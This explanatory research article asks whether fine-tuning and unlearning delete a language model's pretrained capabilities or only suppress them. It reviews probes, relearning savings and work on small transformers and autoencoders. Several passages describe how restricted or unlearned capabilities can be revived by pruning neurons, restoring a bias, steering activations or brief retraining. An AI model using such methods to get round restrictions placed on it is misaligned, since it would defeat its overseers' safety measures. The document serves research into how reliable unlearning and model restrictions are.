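# Does restricting a language model's behaviour remove its pretrained capabilities?

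## How a deleted capability differs from a suppressed one

Developers usually train a language model in two broad stages, first on a large, varied collection of text, then on a much smaller set that shapes it into a product, such as a customer-service agent or a chat assistant that declines certain subjects. After the second stage, the model often stops doing things it could do before. It may reply only in English although it had learned French, or refuse a medical question it would once have answered. Its replies alone can't show whether training deleted the French and the medical knowledge or only suppressed them. Researchers therefore give such models unusual inputs, examine their internal activity, alter a few of their internal numbers, or train them further and measure how quickly the lost skill returns.

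### Two stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The network receives text in small units called tokens (a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its computations, to make the token that came next a little more probable. Grammar, arithmetic, foreign languages and the style of legal briefs all help with that prediction, so the network learns them to varying degrees without anyone teaching them explicitly. The resulting base model will continue almost any kind of text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions.

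Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the pretraining procedure on a smaller, more specific dataset of inputs paired with the answers they want. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is often one to three orders of magnitude lower than in pretraining, according to *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own answers, people or an automatic checker score them, and training makes the highly scored ones more likely.

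Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for this further training by freezing the pretrained weights and training only a small correction to them. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, the adapted layer uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are long, thin matrices. For a *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 and a thin side of 8, training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing *BA* restores the base model exactly, but the adapted model can still behave quite differently from the base model. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Llama-family models lost up to 5.4 points of accuracy on earlier tasks when trained with LoRA or another method that trains only a small fraction of the parameters.

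Restricting a model here means narrowing its operating range, which consists of the inputs that post-training prepares it to handle and the kinds of answer that post-training teaches it to give. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a base model on English conversations about electricity bills. The base model could continue a French novel or a Python script, but both are outside the new model's operating range, and it may now answer a request for a French poem with a paragraph about electricity tariffs. The request is an out-of-distribution input because it is unlike anything in post-training, even though pretraining included many French poems.

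### Why narrow training need not delete the rest

Supervised fine-tuning searches for weights *θ* that make this average small:

*L*(*θ*) = E[ −log *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *x*) ], over pairs (*x*, *y*) from the fine-tuning data

Here *x* is an input, *y* the answer the developer wants, and *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *x*) the probability that the network assigns to that answer. The average covers only the fine-tuning inputs. If these are all English billing questions, two networks that treat them identically have the same loss, even if one is fluent in French and the other knows none, so the objective favours neither. The same is true of reinforcement learning, which scores answers only to the prompts in its training set.

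Whether the model keeps its French then depends on where training starts and what route it takes. Training starts from weights that already encode French and changes them in small steps. This makes survival a natural but fairly weak first guess, because the same weights serve many tasks and a change that improves billing answers can accidentally disrupt French. Such losses are common: researchers have known since the late 1980s that a small network can lose one set of sums almost at once when it learns another, and *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites recent work in which language models often lose some of their pretrained capabilities when trained for one task.

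Training also puts different pressure on a model's outputs and its inner layers. Next-token probabilities sum to one, so every step that makes an English word more likely makes the French alternatives less likely. The layers that recognise French in the input are under no comparable pressure. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) formalises this with two bounds on the information a model carries about a sensitive answer. The amount that shows in the output depends on the final stage, which turns internal activity into words, and can be very small. The amount that remains in the representations, the patterns of activity inside the network, has a lower bound that depends only on the layers below that stage.

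Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that fine-tuning can suppress a capability long before deleting it. They pretrained small transformers (the standard architecture of language models) on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of the expansion rules. The share of excluded rules in the networks' output quickly fell from one half to almost nothing. Yet when an excluded rule appeared in the input, the networks still represented it as equivalent to its permitted synonyms and used it to predict what came next. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

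Their explanation is that the average fine-tuning gradient neither impairs nor conserves the representations of the excluded rules, which erode through random jitter in the updates. They tested this by varying the learning rate *η*. Their optimiser takes steps of roughly size *η* whatever the size of the gradient, so after *t* steps a steady push in one direction moves a weight by about *ηt*, while jitter moves it by about *η*√*t*. The time to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/*η* for the push and 1/*η*² for the jitter. If a steady push changes the output and jitter erodes the representations, tripling the learning rate should make the output change three times sooner and the representations decay nine times sooner. The curves measured at three learning rates matched this prediction. A penalty that held the weights near their pretrained values could preserve the representations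 through the whole run.

The evidence is thinner outside the artificial grammar. Luo and colleagues also pretrained a model of about 34 million parameters on mixed English and French, then continued training on English alone for 100,000 steps. French output collapsed well before step 100, and the French representations began to degrade after step 100, so French was suppressed but intact only very early in the run. In code-writing models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they saw a similar separation between output and representations only in limited cases. Fine-tuning for long enough, or at a high enough learning rate, can damage a capability even though the objective does not require it.

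### What it means to have a capability

Testing whether a capability survives requires a definition that does not depend on the model's replies. Jain and colleagues divide every input *x* into *x*<sub>i</sub>, which specifies the task, and *x*<sub>d</sub>, which carries the data. In "count the letter a in: banana", *x*<sub>i</sub> is the instruction and *x*<sub>d</sub> is "banana". A capability corresponds to a function *f* that maps data to right answers, here "banana" to 3. The model possesses the capability if, for every input in the stated set that specifies this task, a linear readout at some layer yields *f*(*x*<sub>d</sub>). A linear readout is a weighted sum of the activity in that layer.

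The phrase "at some layer" makes the definition useful here. Under this definition, a network that works out the 3 halfway through can still count, even if its later layers replace the 3 with a refusal or with the count of some other letter.

The definition applies to every input in a stated set, so whether a model has a capability depends on which inputs the set includes. Jain and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that handles whole numbers up to 255. It adds 100 and 50 correctly, but 200 plus 100 overflows and gives 44. Similarly, a model may judge the sentiment of English film reviews but fail on Turkish ones. A claim that training removed a capability must therefore specify the inputs too. A model that no longer handles Turkish may still handle English as well as before, and a model that fails on long sums may never have been able to do them. The definition is also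 an ideal. Real models make mistakes, so experimenters settle for accuracy well above that of a suitable comparison.

### Suppressed, weakened, deleted

A capability is suppressed when the network still encodes it but it no longer shows in ordinary use. It is reactivated if it comes back after a change of input, a small internal edit or a little further training. A capability is deleted when the model must relearn it as slowly as a model that never had it. In practice, many capabilities are probably only weakened. The network encodes a weakened capability with more errors or over a smaller set of inputs, and retraining is faster than learning from scratch but still has to repair the encoding.

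Papers on unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget a chosen subject or set of facts, make similar distinctions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks methods by whether they achieve behavioural suppression, attenuation of the representation, or true forgetting, which it equates with retraining from scratch without the material. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) calls forgetting reversible if brief retraining restores performance nearly to the original model's level. A model that had never seen the material would also reach that level eventually, so the definition of deletion above compares how quickly models get there.

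### Four tests and the way each one misleads

The easiest test is to change the prompt. The experimenter asks for the missing skill in another language or format, or in a setting closer to pretraining text, and sees whether it appears. Success can mislead, because language models can learn a skill from examples in their input. A model given several worked translations, for instance, may have picked up the skill from those examples. To check for this, the experimenter gives the same prompt to a control model, a comparable one that never learned the capability. If the control also succeeds, the prompt taught the skill.

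A failed test can also be misleading, because the model may still have the capability. Xu and colleagues found that putting five examples of the forgotten material in the prompt did not revive models whose performance had collapsed, but retraining did. Luo and colleagues gave their fine-tuned networks the first half of a sequence in the artificial grammar, written partly with excluded rules. The networks nearly always finished it with permitted rules, but the second half usually fitted the first, which means that they had correctly interpreted rules they would no longer use.

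Experimenters can use a linear probe to examine a model's internal activity instead of its output. They record that activity on many labelled inputs, train a simple classifier to predict the labels from it, and test the classifier on fresh inputs. However, some of the classifier's accuracy may come from its own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect by giving every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, which a probe can only memorise. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on real part-of-speech labels and 92.8% on the arbitrary ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26.0 for the linear one, so the linear probe's accuracy is much stronger evidence about the network.

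Another way to avoid this problem is to train the probe without the lost material. Luo and colleagues trained their probes only on permitted rules and tested them on excluded ones, so a high score could not come from the probes having learned the excluded rules. Even when a probe is sound, the network may not use the information the probe finds. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes cases in which a probe predicts a property that is irrelevant to the network's own task. A linear probe that finds nothing may also have missed information that the network encodes nonlinearly.

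Small internal edits come closer to a causal test. An experimenter can prune a network by setting some of its weights or units to zero, restore a bias (the constant that sets how easily a unit responds), or steer the model by adding a fixed pattern to the activity of one layer. The reasoning is that a handful of changed numbers could hardly contain a skill, so if the skill reappears, the rest of the network must have held it. Jain and colleagues recovered a counting skill by pruning a few neurons. But an edit may raise an output without restoring any discrimination. For example, a French detector that responds to every text still can't tell French from other languages. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports an edit to a silenced output that made it respond more strongly when its target was absent than when it was present. Edits therefore need testing on inputs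 that should produce no response.

The relearning test trains the restricted model on the missing skill and counts the steps until it reaches a set level, then does the same with a control model. Choosing the control takes the most care in this test, because fast relearning may come from related knowledge. A model that has forgotten Portuguese but kept Spanish will relearn Portuguese quickly, so comparing it with a control that knows neither language would make its Portuguese look better preserved than it is.

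### Reading a relearning saving

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus based nearly all of his 1885 memory experiments on measuring how long relearning takes. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives his formula as (*L* − *L*<sub>*t*</sub>)/*L*, where *L* is the time a person first took to learn a list and *L*<sub>*t*</sub> is the time they took to relearn it later. For language models, *L* usually comes from the control. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the method to speech models and a forgotten language. It checks accuracy every 100 training steps and interpolates to find when each model crosses the threshold.

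Suppose a base model can translate English into Welsh, but stops producing Welsh after its developer fine-tunes it to summarise English contracts. A control model has the same design, the same pretraining text minus the Welsh, and the same fine-tuning. Both models then train on the same Welsh translations until they get 80% of a test set right. Suppose the first model takes 400 steps, which is 90% fewer than the 4,000 the control takes.

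If the control is fair, the result rules out deletion, because pretraining on Welsh text left something in the weights that survived fine-tuning on contracts and cut the training needed to reach the threshold by a factor of ten. That figure measures training time, and how time relates to knowledge is unknown, so it does not show that 90% of the Welsh survived. A threshold of 50% might have given a different reduction. The figure is also consistent with either an intact ability to translate that the model refuses to use or a weakened one with half its vocabulary gone. A probe, or the model's behaviour in its first few training steps, could help distinguish the two.

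The models' starting scores also affect the measured saving. If the restricted model begins at 30% and the control at 5%, some of the saving is a head start. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) reports this problem in models that had only partly forgotten a set of facts. Their initial lead over the control was larger than the measured saving, and the paper claims only that the saving stayed positive after an adjustment for the lead. The training text matters too, as Xu and colleagues found that retraining on the forgotten material itself restores performance faster than retraining on other text. Retraining on half of the Welsh vocabulary and testing on the other half would be more informative, because the training text would not contain the answers.

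If the restricted model had also taken 4,000 steps, the saving would be zero and the Welsh would, by definition, be deleted. That conclusion could be wrong, because deep suppression also takes time to undo. *DETER* (2026) describes models that learned to suppress medical predictions during pretraining. They needed more medical text to catch up than models whose pretraining data had the medical text filtered out, and the gap widened with model size. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned one class of image with a control retrained without that class. Every unlearned model regained less of the class than the control on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces, though each figure comes from a single run.

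Luo and colleagues found that a relearning test and a probe can disagree about whether a capability has been deleted. After their networks had lost the output but before they had lost the representations, they relearned the higher-level rules of the grammar much faster than a fresh network learned them. They were slower than a fresh network on the simplest rules from every starting point tried (with one random seed), because a fresh network learns those rules within very few steps, while the fine-tuned one first had to undo its suppression. The relearning test alone would therefore classify the simplest rules as deleted, even though a probe could still read the excluded rules almost perfectly in the early part of that period.

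## Small transformers whose pretrained skills are known in advance

Experimenters can more easily tell whether training deleted a skill or suppressed it when they know exactly which skills the network had. Nobody has such a list for a full-size language model, so in 2023 Jain and colleagues, in an early study of the question, tested three kinds of small transformer: one whose weights come directly from a computer program, one trained on a few exercises with strings of letters, and one trained to write children's stories. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying capability and usually adds a thin transformation over it, which makes the capability appear to be gone. The strength of the evidence for this depends on the learning rate, how well pretraining taught the skills, and whether the new task still needs the old skill.

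### A network compiled to count one letter

Tracr is a software library that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, without training. Jain and colleagues used it to build a three-block network that counts the letter *a* in a string made from the first nine letters of the alphabet. The program marks each position that holds an *a* and adds up the marks. This is visible in the network's attention map, which records how much each position in the string draws on every other, because all positions draw only on the *a*s.

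They then fine-tuned the network to count *b* instead. In some fine-tuning datasets, they planted a shortcut by using strings in which the count of *b* exceeded the count of *a* by a fixed number. A network trained on such strings can learn to count *b*, or it can keep counting *a* and add that number.

Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If *f* is the pretrained function, here the count of *a*, the fine-tuned network computes *g*(*f*(*x*<sub>d</sub>)), where *g* is the small transformation learned in fine-tuning. Whether this is a good solution depends on how relevant *f* is to the new task. A capability is strongly relevant if *g* and *f* together give the right answer on every input from the distribution that the fine-tuning data were drawn from, and weakly relevant if they do so only on the fine-tuning data. Counting *a* is weakly relevant to counting *b*, because the sum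 is wrong for any string without the planted difference. Their example from ordinary language is a model that must continue a film review in the same mood. Spotting negative words usually works but fails on "definitely not bad", whereas recognising sentiment works there too.

When every fine-tuning string contained the planted difference, the compiled network learned to use it as a shortcut. It scored between 94% and 100% on test strings with the difference, at all four learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1. On strings without it, the network scored at most 2.2%, but its attention map still focused on the *a*s. Setting a single weight to zero improved its accuracy at counting *a* by more than 60%. The pruned network still gave different answers, so the improvement did not come from repeating one common number. The same edit did not produce a comparable improvement in networks trained without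 the shortcut, as one would expect if they had no wrapper to remove.

### Five exercises on strings of letters

A compiled network has only one skill, its weights are unusually sparse, and it needed a little random noise before it would train stably. For a case closer to normal practice, Jain and colleagues trained transformers of about 3 million parameters from scratch on strings from an artificial grammar, much like the one Luo and colleagues used. Each input began with a token naming an exercise and a token naming a letter, followed by the string and the answer. The five exercises included counting how often a letter appeared in the last 40 positions and finding where a letter occurred for the sixth time.

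Pretraining covered all five exercises. In the counting exercise, the letter to count was *b* in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of cases and *a* in most of the rest, with some *c* in the 30% condition. Fine-tuning then trained the models only on counting *b*, for 10,000 steps. The planted shortcut, in which *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*, was present in none, half, 80% or all of the fine-tuning strings. The main experiments used fine-tuning learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.000001, a tenth and a hundredth of the average rate in pretraining.

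The frequency of *b* in pretraining determines which skills fine-tuning can build on. After 200,000 pretraining steps, all the models counted *a* almost perfectly. The models rarely trained to count *b* did so correctly 27.1% of the time, against 99.9% for the other two groups. Counting *b* was therefore a strongly relevant skill for two groups, while the third had to learn it or rely on counting *a*. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning at the larger of the two rates, on test strings without the shortcut.

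| Share of *b* in pretraining | Shortcut in fine-tuning | Counting *a* | Counting *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | never | 10.2% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | always | 17.5% | 0% |
| 10% | never | 85.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | always | 13.5% | 3.6% |
| 30% | never | 97.5% | 100% |
| 30% | always | 41.2% | 19.6% |

Without the shortcut, models that could already count *b* mostly kept their ability to count *a*, although fine-tuning did not require it. This is probably because they had little left to learn, so training changed them little. With the shortcut in every string, even models that had counted *b* with 99.9% accuracy lost most of that accuracy on strings outside the new operating range, although they were being trained to count *b*.

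Frequency seems to matter because it affects what the model has learned by the time fine-tuning starts. After only 50,000 pretraining steps, the models that saw *b* in 10% of cases counted it correctly 15.8% of the time. Fine-tuning without the shortcut then cut their accuracy on *a* to 10.9%, while the longer-trained models kept 85.3%.

Jain and colleagues also looked inside the models that had rarely practised *b* for a wrapper, by searching for neurons whose removal would help with the old task. They computed the loss *L* on counting *a* and its gradient with respect to every weight. Setting a weight *w* to zero changes the loss by roughly −*w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, so removing the weights with the largest product of value and gradient should help most. They scored neurons, meaning rows of a weight matrix, in the same way. At the smaller learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability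 to count *a*, and accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell correspondingly. Jain and colleagues take these neurons to be the wrapper.

Linear probes gave similar results. The experimenters trained one on the output of each of the six blocks, at the position where the model gives its answer. In most conditions, the probes could recover the count of *a* about as well as in the base model. Their accuracy dropped clearly only when the larger learning rate was used on a model that had rarely been trained to count *b*.

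The shortcut experiments have a weakness as evidence about suppressed skills, however. A model that answers "count *a*, then add one" still uses its old skill on every input, so the fine-tuning objective rewards keeping that skill intact. Fine-tuning a customer-service model does not reward keeping its French in this way. The rows without the shortcut are the better analogy, because there counting *a* doesn't help with the new task. In those rows, the share of the old behaviour that survived ranged from nearly all to very little.

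### Training in the reverse direction

For these cases, the more useful test is relearning, which Jain and colleagues call reverse fine-tuning. They took a model that had been pretrained to count *a* and then fine-tuned to count *b*, and fine-tuned it to count *a* again, using a deliberately lower learning rate than in the first fine-tuning. Their control model was pretrained to count *b* and then fine-tuned to count *a*. This control is demanding because the model already has a counting routine and only has to apply it to another letter.

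Models that had learned *b* well in pretraining recovered the skill within 100 to 1,000 steps, even where fine-tuning on shortcut data had stopped them from showing it. Models with little pretraining on *b* needed about 3,000 steps. The control needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the larger learning rate.

Ebbinghaus's formula gives a saving of 78% to 98% for the models with the well-learned skill and 33% for the others. Jain and colleagues describe the slower recovery as only slightly slower, which is fair on a logarithmic scale, but a 33% saving is compatible with fine-tuning having weakened the skill considerably. The figures may also understate how much the restricted models retained, because the control had the advantage of a higher learning rate.

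Fine-tuning on *b* was not meant to remove the ability to count *a*, so Jain and colleagues also ran a version that was. They trained the model to give the number of *b*s when asked for the number of *a*s. Relearning the right answer afterwards took about as few steps as in the ordinary experiment, and fewer than for the control or a model trained from scratch. Probes could still recover the true count. In a related test, models that had learned *b* well still counted *a* perfectly when the request came in a form that fine-tuning had left alone.

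Mixing examples of the pretraining task into the fine-tuning data also helped keep the old skill visible. In models that had rarely been trained on *b*, the skill was less visible when those examples made up a smaller share of the mixture, which Jain and colleagues varied between 50% and 0.1%.

### Stories without twists

For a more realistic test than counting letters, Jain and colleagues trained 91-million-parameter models on TinyStories-Instruct, a collection of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. Each story comes with an instruction that lists features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. After 30,000 training steps, the models followed such instructions to write coherent stories of several paragraphs.

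Jain and colleagues then tried to train the twists away in three ways. Filtering removed every story with a twist from the fine-tuning data. Mix and match did the same but also relabelled the feature "foreshadowing" as "twist", so the twist instruction now meant foreshadowing. Randomisation added the twist instruction to stories that had none, which taught the model to ignore it. Afterwards they trained each model on stories that all had twists and measured how often the stories it generated contained one. They detected twists with a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model that was 92% accurate on test stories. The control model was pretrained only on stories without twists. The table shows the results for models restricted at the larger learning rate.

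| Model | Step 0 | Step 30 | Step 300 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering, mix and match | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering, randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The restricted models returned to writing twists sooner than the control learned to, but two of the three had not stopped. Before any retraining, the filtered model put a twist in 44% of its stories, and evidently in 69% at the smaller learning rate. The quick recovery therefore shows little about what fine-tuning does to a skill that has disappeared from the output.

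The randomised models give the fair comparison because they started level with the control, at 12%. After 30 steps they wrote twists in 56% of stories (44% at the smaller learning rate), against 31% for the control. After 300 steps they did so in 69% (81%), against 44%. By step 3,000 the control had caught up. All but one of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories. If so, the randomised models' lead was between two and six stories.

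The loss on stories with twists is a steadier measure because it covers every token. In the restricted models it fell steeply within 30 to 300 steps and went lower than the control's ever did. Probes that predicted from internal activity whether a story had a twist lost very little accuracy at the smaller learning rate and somewhat more at the larger. For three other features that nobody had tried to remove, the probes were about equally accurate on all the models, including the control, so the small drop in accuracy was specific to twists. However, the probes measure whether a model can recognise a twist, and Jain and colleagues assume that a model needs this ability to write one.

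### When fine-tuning changed the computation

The exceptions mostly involve higher learning rates. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the compiled network at a rate of 0.01 without the shortcut, its positions began attending to the *b*s as well as the *a*s. The old routine was still there, and reverse fine-tuning at a very small rate brought it back. At 0.1, fine-tuning distorted the compiled routine, the network learned to count *b* by other means, and reverse fine-tuning at a small rate could not restore the count of *a*. With the shortcut in every string, the network continued to attend to the *a*s even at the higher rates.

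Another compiled network was more fragile. Its program found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in its first block and reading off the fifth in its last. Fine-tuning then trained it to find the letter at a different rank. The simplest way to do this was to keep the sorting step and read from a different position. The network did so only at the lowest learning rate, 0.0001, where it scored 91.1% without the shortcut. At every higher rate the sorting step broke. Accuracy was 28.5% at 0.001 and 52.6% at 0.01, but 99.3% at 0.1, presumably because training at that rate could build a new method.

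The 1/*η*² rule that Luo and colleagues found for the decay of representations helps explain why the learning rate matters so much. If the rule also held for the letter-counting models, 10,000 fine-tuning steps at the larger rate would have eroded their representations as much as a million at the smaller one. This is consistent with the one case in which probes could no longer recover the count of *a*, but the 2023 experiments did not vary the number of steps enough to test it.

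Luo and colleagues also checked that continued suppression was not causing the decay. They changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of any token already far less likely than the model's first choice. The excluded rules then settled at a low, steady rate in the output, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, moves the weights away from their pretrained values over roughly 1/(*ηλ*) steps, where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is the decay strength. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a *λ* of 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. When this time was shorter than the time the jitter needed, the representations disappeared sooner than they did without decay, but the output changed no faster. Two developers could therefore obtain models that behave identically in ordinary use but retain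 different amounts of the excluded skill because of settings they chose for other reasons.

### Evidence from larger models

The 2023 experiments used tiny networks and tasks that suit the hypothesis. Each task has an exact answer, the networks learned only a few tasks in pretraining, and the new task was closely related to the old one. Later work on larger models bears on the claim that fine-tuning builds new performance out of existing abilities, and on the separate claim that abilities survive fine-tuning even when the new task does not need them.

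A fair amount of evidence suggests that fine-tuning reuses pretrained mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on how networks compute their answers, cites Jain and colleagues among recent work suggesting that current fine-tuning makes mainly shallow edits to existing representations and circuitry. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) followed the circuit, or set of cooperating components, that lets a model complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Fine-tuning on this task strengthened the components already performing it and led others to take on the same functions. No new mechanism appeared, even with longer training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists further cases, including one in which fine-tuning strengthened a model's existing circuit for tracking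 entities and another in which preference training bypassed a pretrained ability without removing it.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) objects that earlier studies fine-tuned models on tasks they could already do, which leaves little need for new circuits. It instead tests five mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning produced real improvement. New circuits emerged, and the connections between components changed more than the components themselves. This matches the letter-counting results, in which models that had rarely practised *b* changed the most. The finding limits the claim about reuse, but it doesn't show that the old abilities disappeared, because a network can acquire a new circuit and keep an old one.

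*TuCo* (2025) treats wrappers as a finding about synthetic tasks. For language models, it instead measures how much fine-tuning contributes to each response. This can show that fine-tuning strongly influenced a particular answer, but not whether the model could still produce the answer it would have given before fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning, larger models often perform worse on their old skills than the wrapper account suggests. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on medical material improved its answers to medical questions but drastically reduced its accuracy in mathematical reasoning. Of 14 combinations of model and fine-tuning task, 13 showed a collapse on at least one benchmark. The paper subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds that the difference consists of a few strong directions, which carry the new task, and a broad remainder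 that looks like a random matrix. This remainder resembles the accumulated jitter that Luo and colleagues describe. The paper aims to repair the lost skills without retraining. Because the repair can draw on the base model's weights, which already contain the mathematical skill, its success would not show that the fine-tuned model had kept that skill.

Luo and colleagues ran the closest repetition of reverse fine-tuning on natural language, and their result gives less support to the idea that pretrained capabilities survive. They took their 34-million-parameter bilingual model at several points in its English-only training, trained it on mixed English and French again, and compared it with a model pretrained only on English and with an untrained model. After 100 steps of English-only training, the bilingual model recovered French almost at once. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly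 as long as the model pretrained only on English, which had never seen French. Both learned French faster than the untrained model, presumably because English had taught them much that the two languages share.

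## An autoencoder trained to stop reporting one feature

Jain and colleagues found the wrapper indirectly, by removing neurons until the old answer came back. In a much smaller network, one can write down exactly what each part of the input contributes and track that contribution through training. Samanta and colleagues did this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained it to reconstruct 16 quantities, then to stop reporting one of them. Whether that quantity remained recoverable depended mainly on which weights the second round of training could change.

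### Sixteen features in four dimensions

Each input *x* is a list of 16 numbers, or features. A feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, with a value between 0.2 and 1. Otherwise it is zero. The network computes

*h* = *Ex*, then *x̂* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*)

The encoder *E* turns the 16 numbers into a hidden vector *h* of four numbers. The decoder *U* and 16 biases *b* turn *h* into 16 scores, and ReLU replaces every negative score with zero. The result, *x̂*, is the reconstruction.

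The encoder only multiplies and adds, so each feature contributes its own fixed direction in the four-dimensional space, scaled by its value. Sixteen directions cannot all be at right angles in four dimensions, so some must overlap. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions holds them in superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn to do this when features are usually absent, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. Some pairs of features ended up pointing in exactly opposite directions.

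*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest such pair. Two features that are either 0 or 1 share a single number, *h* = *f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub>. ReLU(*h*) recovers the first and ReLU(−*h*) the second, except when both are present and cancel out. If each is independently present 10% of the time, they cancel in 1% of inputs, and the readout explains 89% of each feature's variance. A linear readout can't explain more than 50%, however rare the features are.

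Samanta and colleagues made two features, A and B, point in opposite directions, each with a length of 0.2, and froze the encoder while the decoder learned to reconstruct. Training can also produce this arrangement without it being imposed. In 1,200 further runs with a trainable encoder, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of the 240 runs where they occurred independently, and in 116 of the 240 where they never occurred together. In the language models GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports nearly opposite pairs among the directions that are active most often.

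### Why removing the axis removes both

The obvious way to erase B is to remove the hidden vector's component along B's direction. This leaves A with a fraction 1 − *ρ*² of its squared length, where *ρ* is the cosine of the angle between A's direction and B's. A loses nothing if the directions are at right angles (*ρ* = 0) and is erased along with B if they are opposite (*ρ* = −1).

A cleverer linear edit can erase B and keep A intact, but it must stretch some other hidden vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the cosine between the two directions. The factor is 2.3 for a cosine of −0.9 and 7.1 for −0.99. No linear edit works when the directions are exactly opposite. In 30 networks with opposite directions, deleting B's direction reduced detection of B to chance and raised the error on A from 0.0203 to 0.0457. Shared directions may cause similar damage in larger models.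 *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) found that unlearning reduced retained performance about four times as much in the most entangled language models as in the least entangled.

Training can silence B's output without affecting A. Each output has its own row of decoder weights and its own bias, so with the encoder frozen, training can change only B's row and bias. This is one reason training might hide a feature when removing it would harm other features.

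### How the threshold hides a useful score

After the network had learned to reconstruct, Samanta and colleagues trained it for another 5,000 steps to minimise

*L* = E[ (1/16) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*x̂*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)² + *x̂*<sub>B</sub>² ]

The first term still rewards accurate reconstruction of all 16 features, including B. The second penalises any output for B and carries 16 times the weight of B's share of the first. If B's true value is *t*, the output that minimises their sum is *t*/17. Shrinking the old output to a seventeenth of its size would therefore be ideal, and it would distinguish inputs with B from inputs without it exactly as well as before. Training didn't reach that solution, and in many networks it pushed nearly all of B's scores below zero, where ReLU turned them into identical zeros.

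For an input that contains only B, with value *m*, B's score before ReLU is *z* = *qm* + *b*<sub>B</sub>. The gain *q* measures how strongly B raises its own score. If A is present instead, it lowers B's score by the same amount, because its direction is opposite to B's. After suppression, *q* was still positive in all 100 networks with opposite directions.

Suppose *q* is 0.8 and suppression has lowered the bias to −0.8. An input with only B at 0.5 scores −0.4, an empty input scores −0.8, and an input with only A at 0.5 scores −1.2. The scores are in the right order, but the output is zero in all three cases. Raising the bias to −0.1 changes the scores to 0.3, −0.1 and −0.5, so the output is now positive only when B is present.

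### Restoring one bias

Samanta and colleagues restored the bias they had saved before suppression and changed no other weight. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input with B gets a higher output than a randomly chosen input without it. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The average AUROC across the 100 networks was 0.505 after suppression and 0.815 after restoring the bias. With a decision threshold set on separate inputs, the restored output detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it and gave false alarms on 1.09% of the rest. Since one input in ten contains B, nearly four in five alarms would be correct.

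In a separate set of 30 networks, the AUROC for detecting B was 0.853 before suppression, 0.504 after it and 0.820 with B's bias restored. Restoring B's decoder weights but not its bias gave only 0.557, so most of the lost detection had depended on a single number, the bias. Even with the bias restored, the networks reconstructed B's value poorly. In the 100 networks, the mean squared error on inputs containing B was 0.223, compared with 0.397 under suppression.

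Replacing ReLU with the absolute value of the score also makes the silent output respond. In the example above, this would turn −0.4, −0.8 and −1.2 into 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, so the output would be strongest when only A is present and weakest when only B is. All 100 real networks behaved this way, ranking inputs with only A above matched inputs with only B. On an empty input, the average output for B was 0.766. On ordinary mixed inputs, the AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing.

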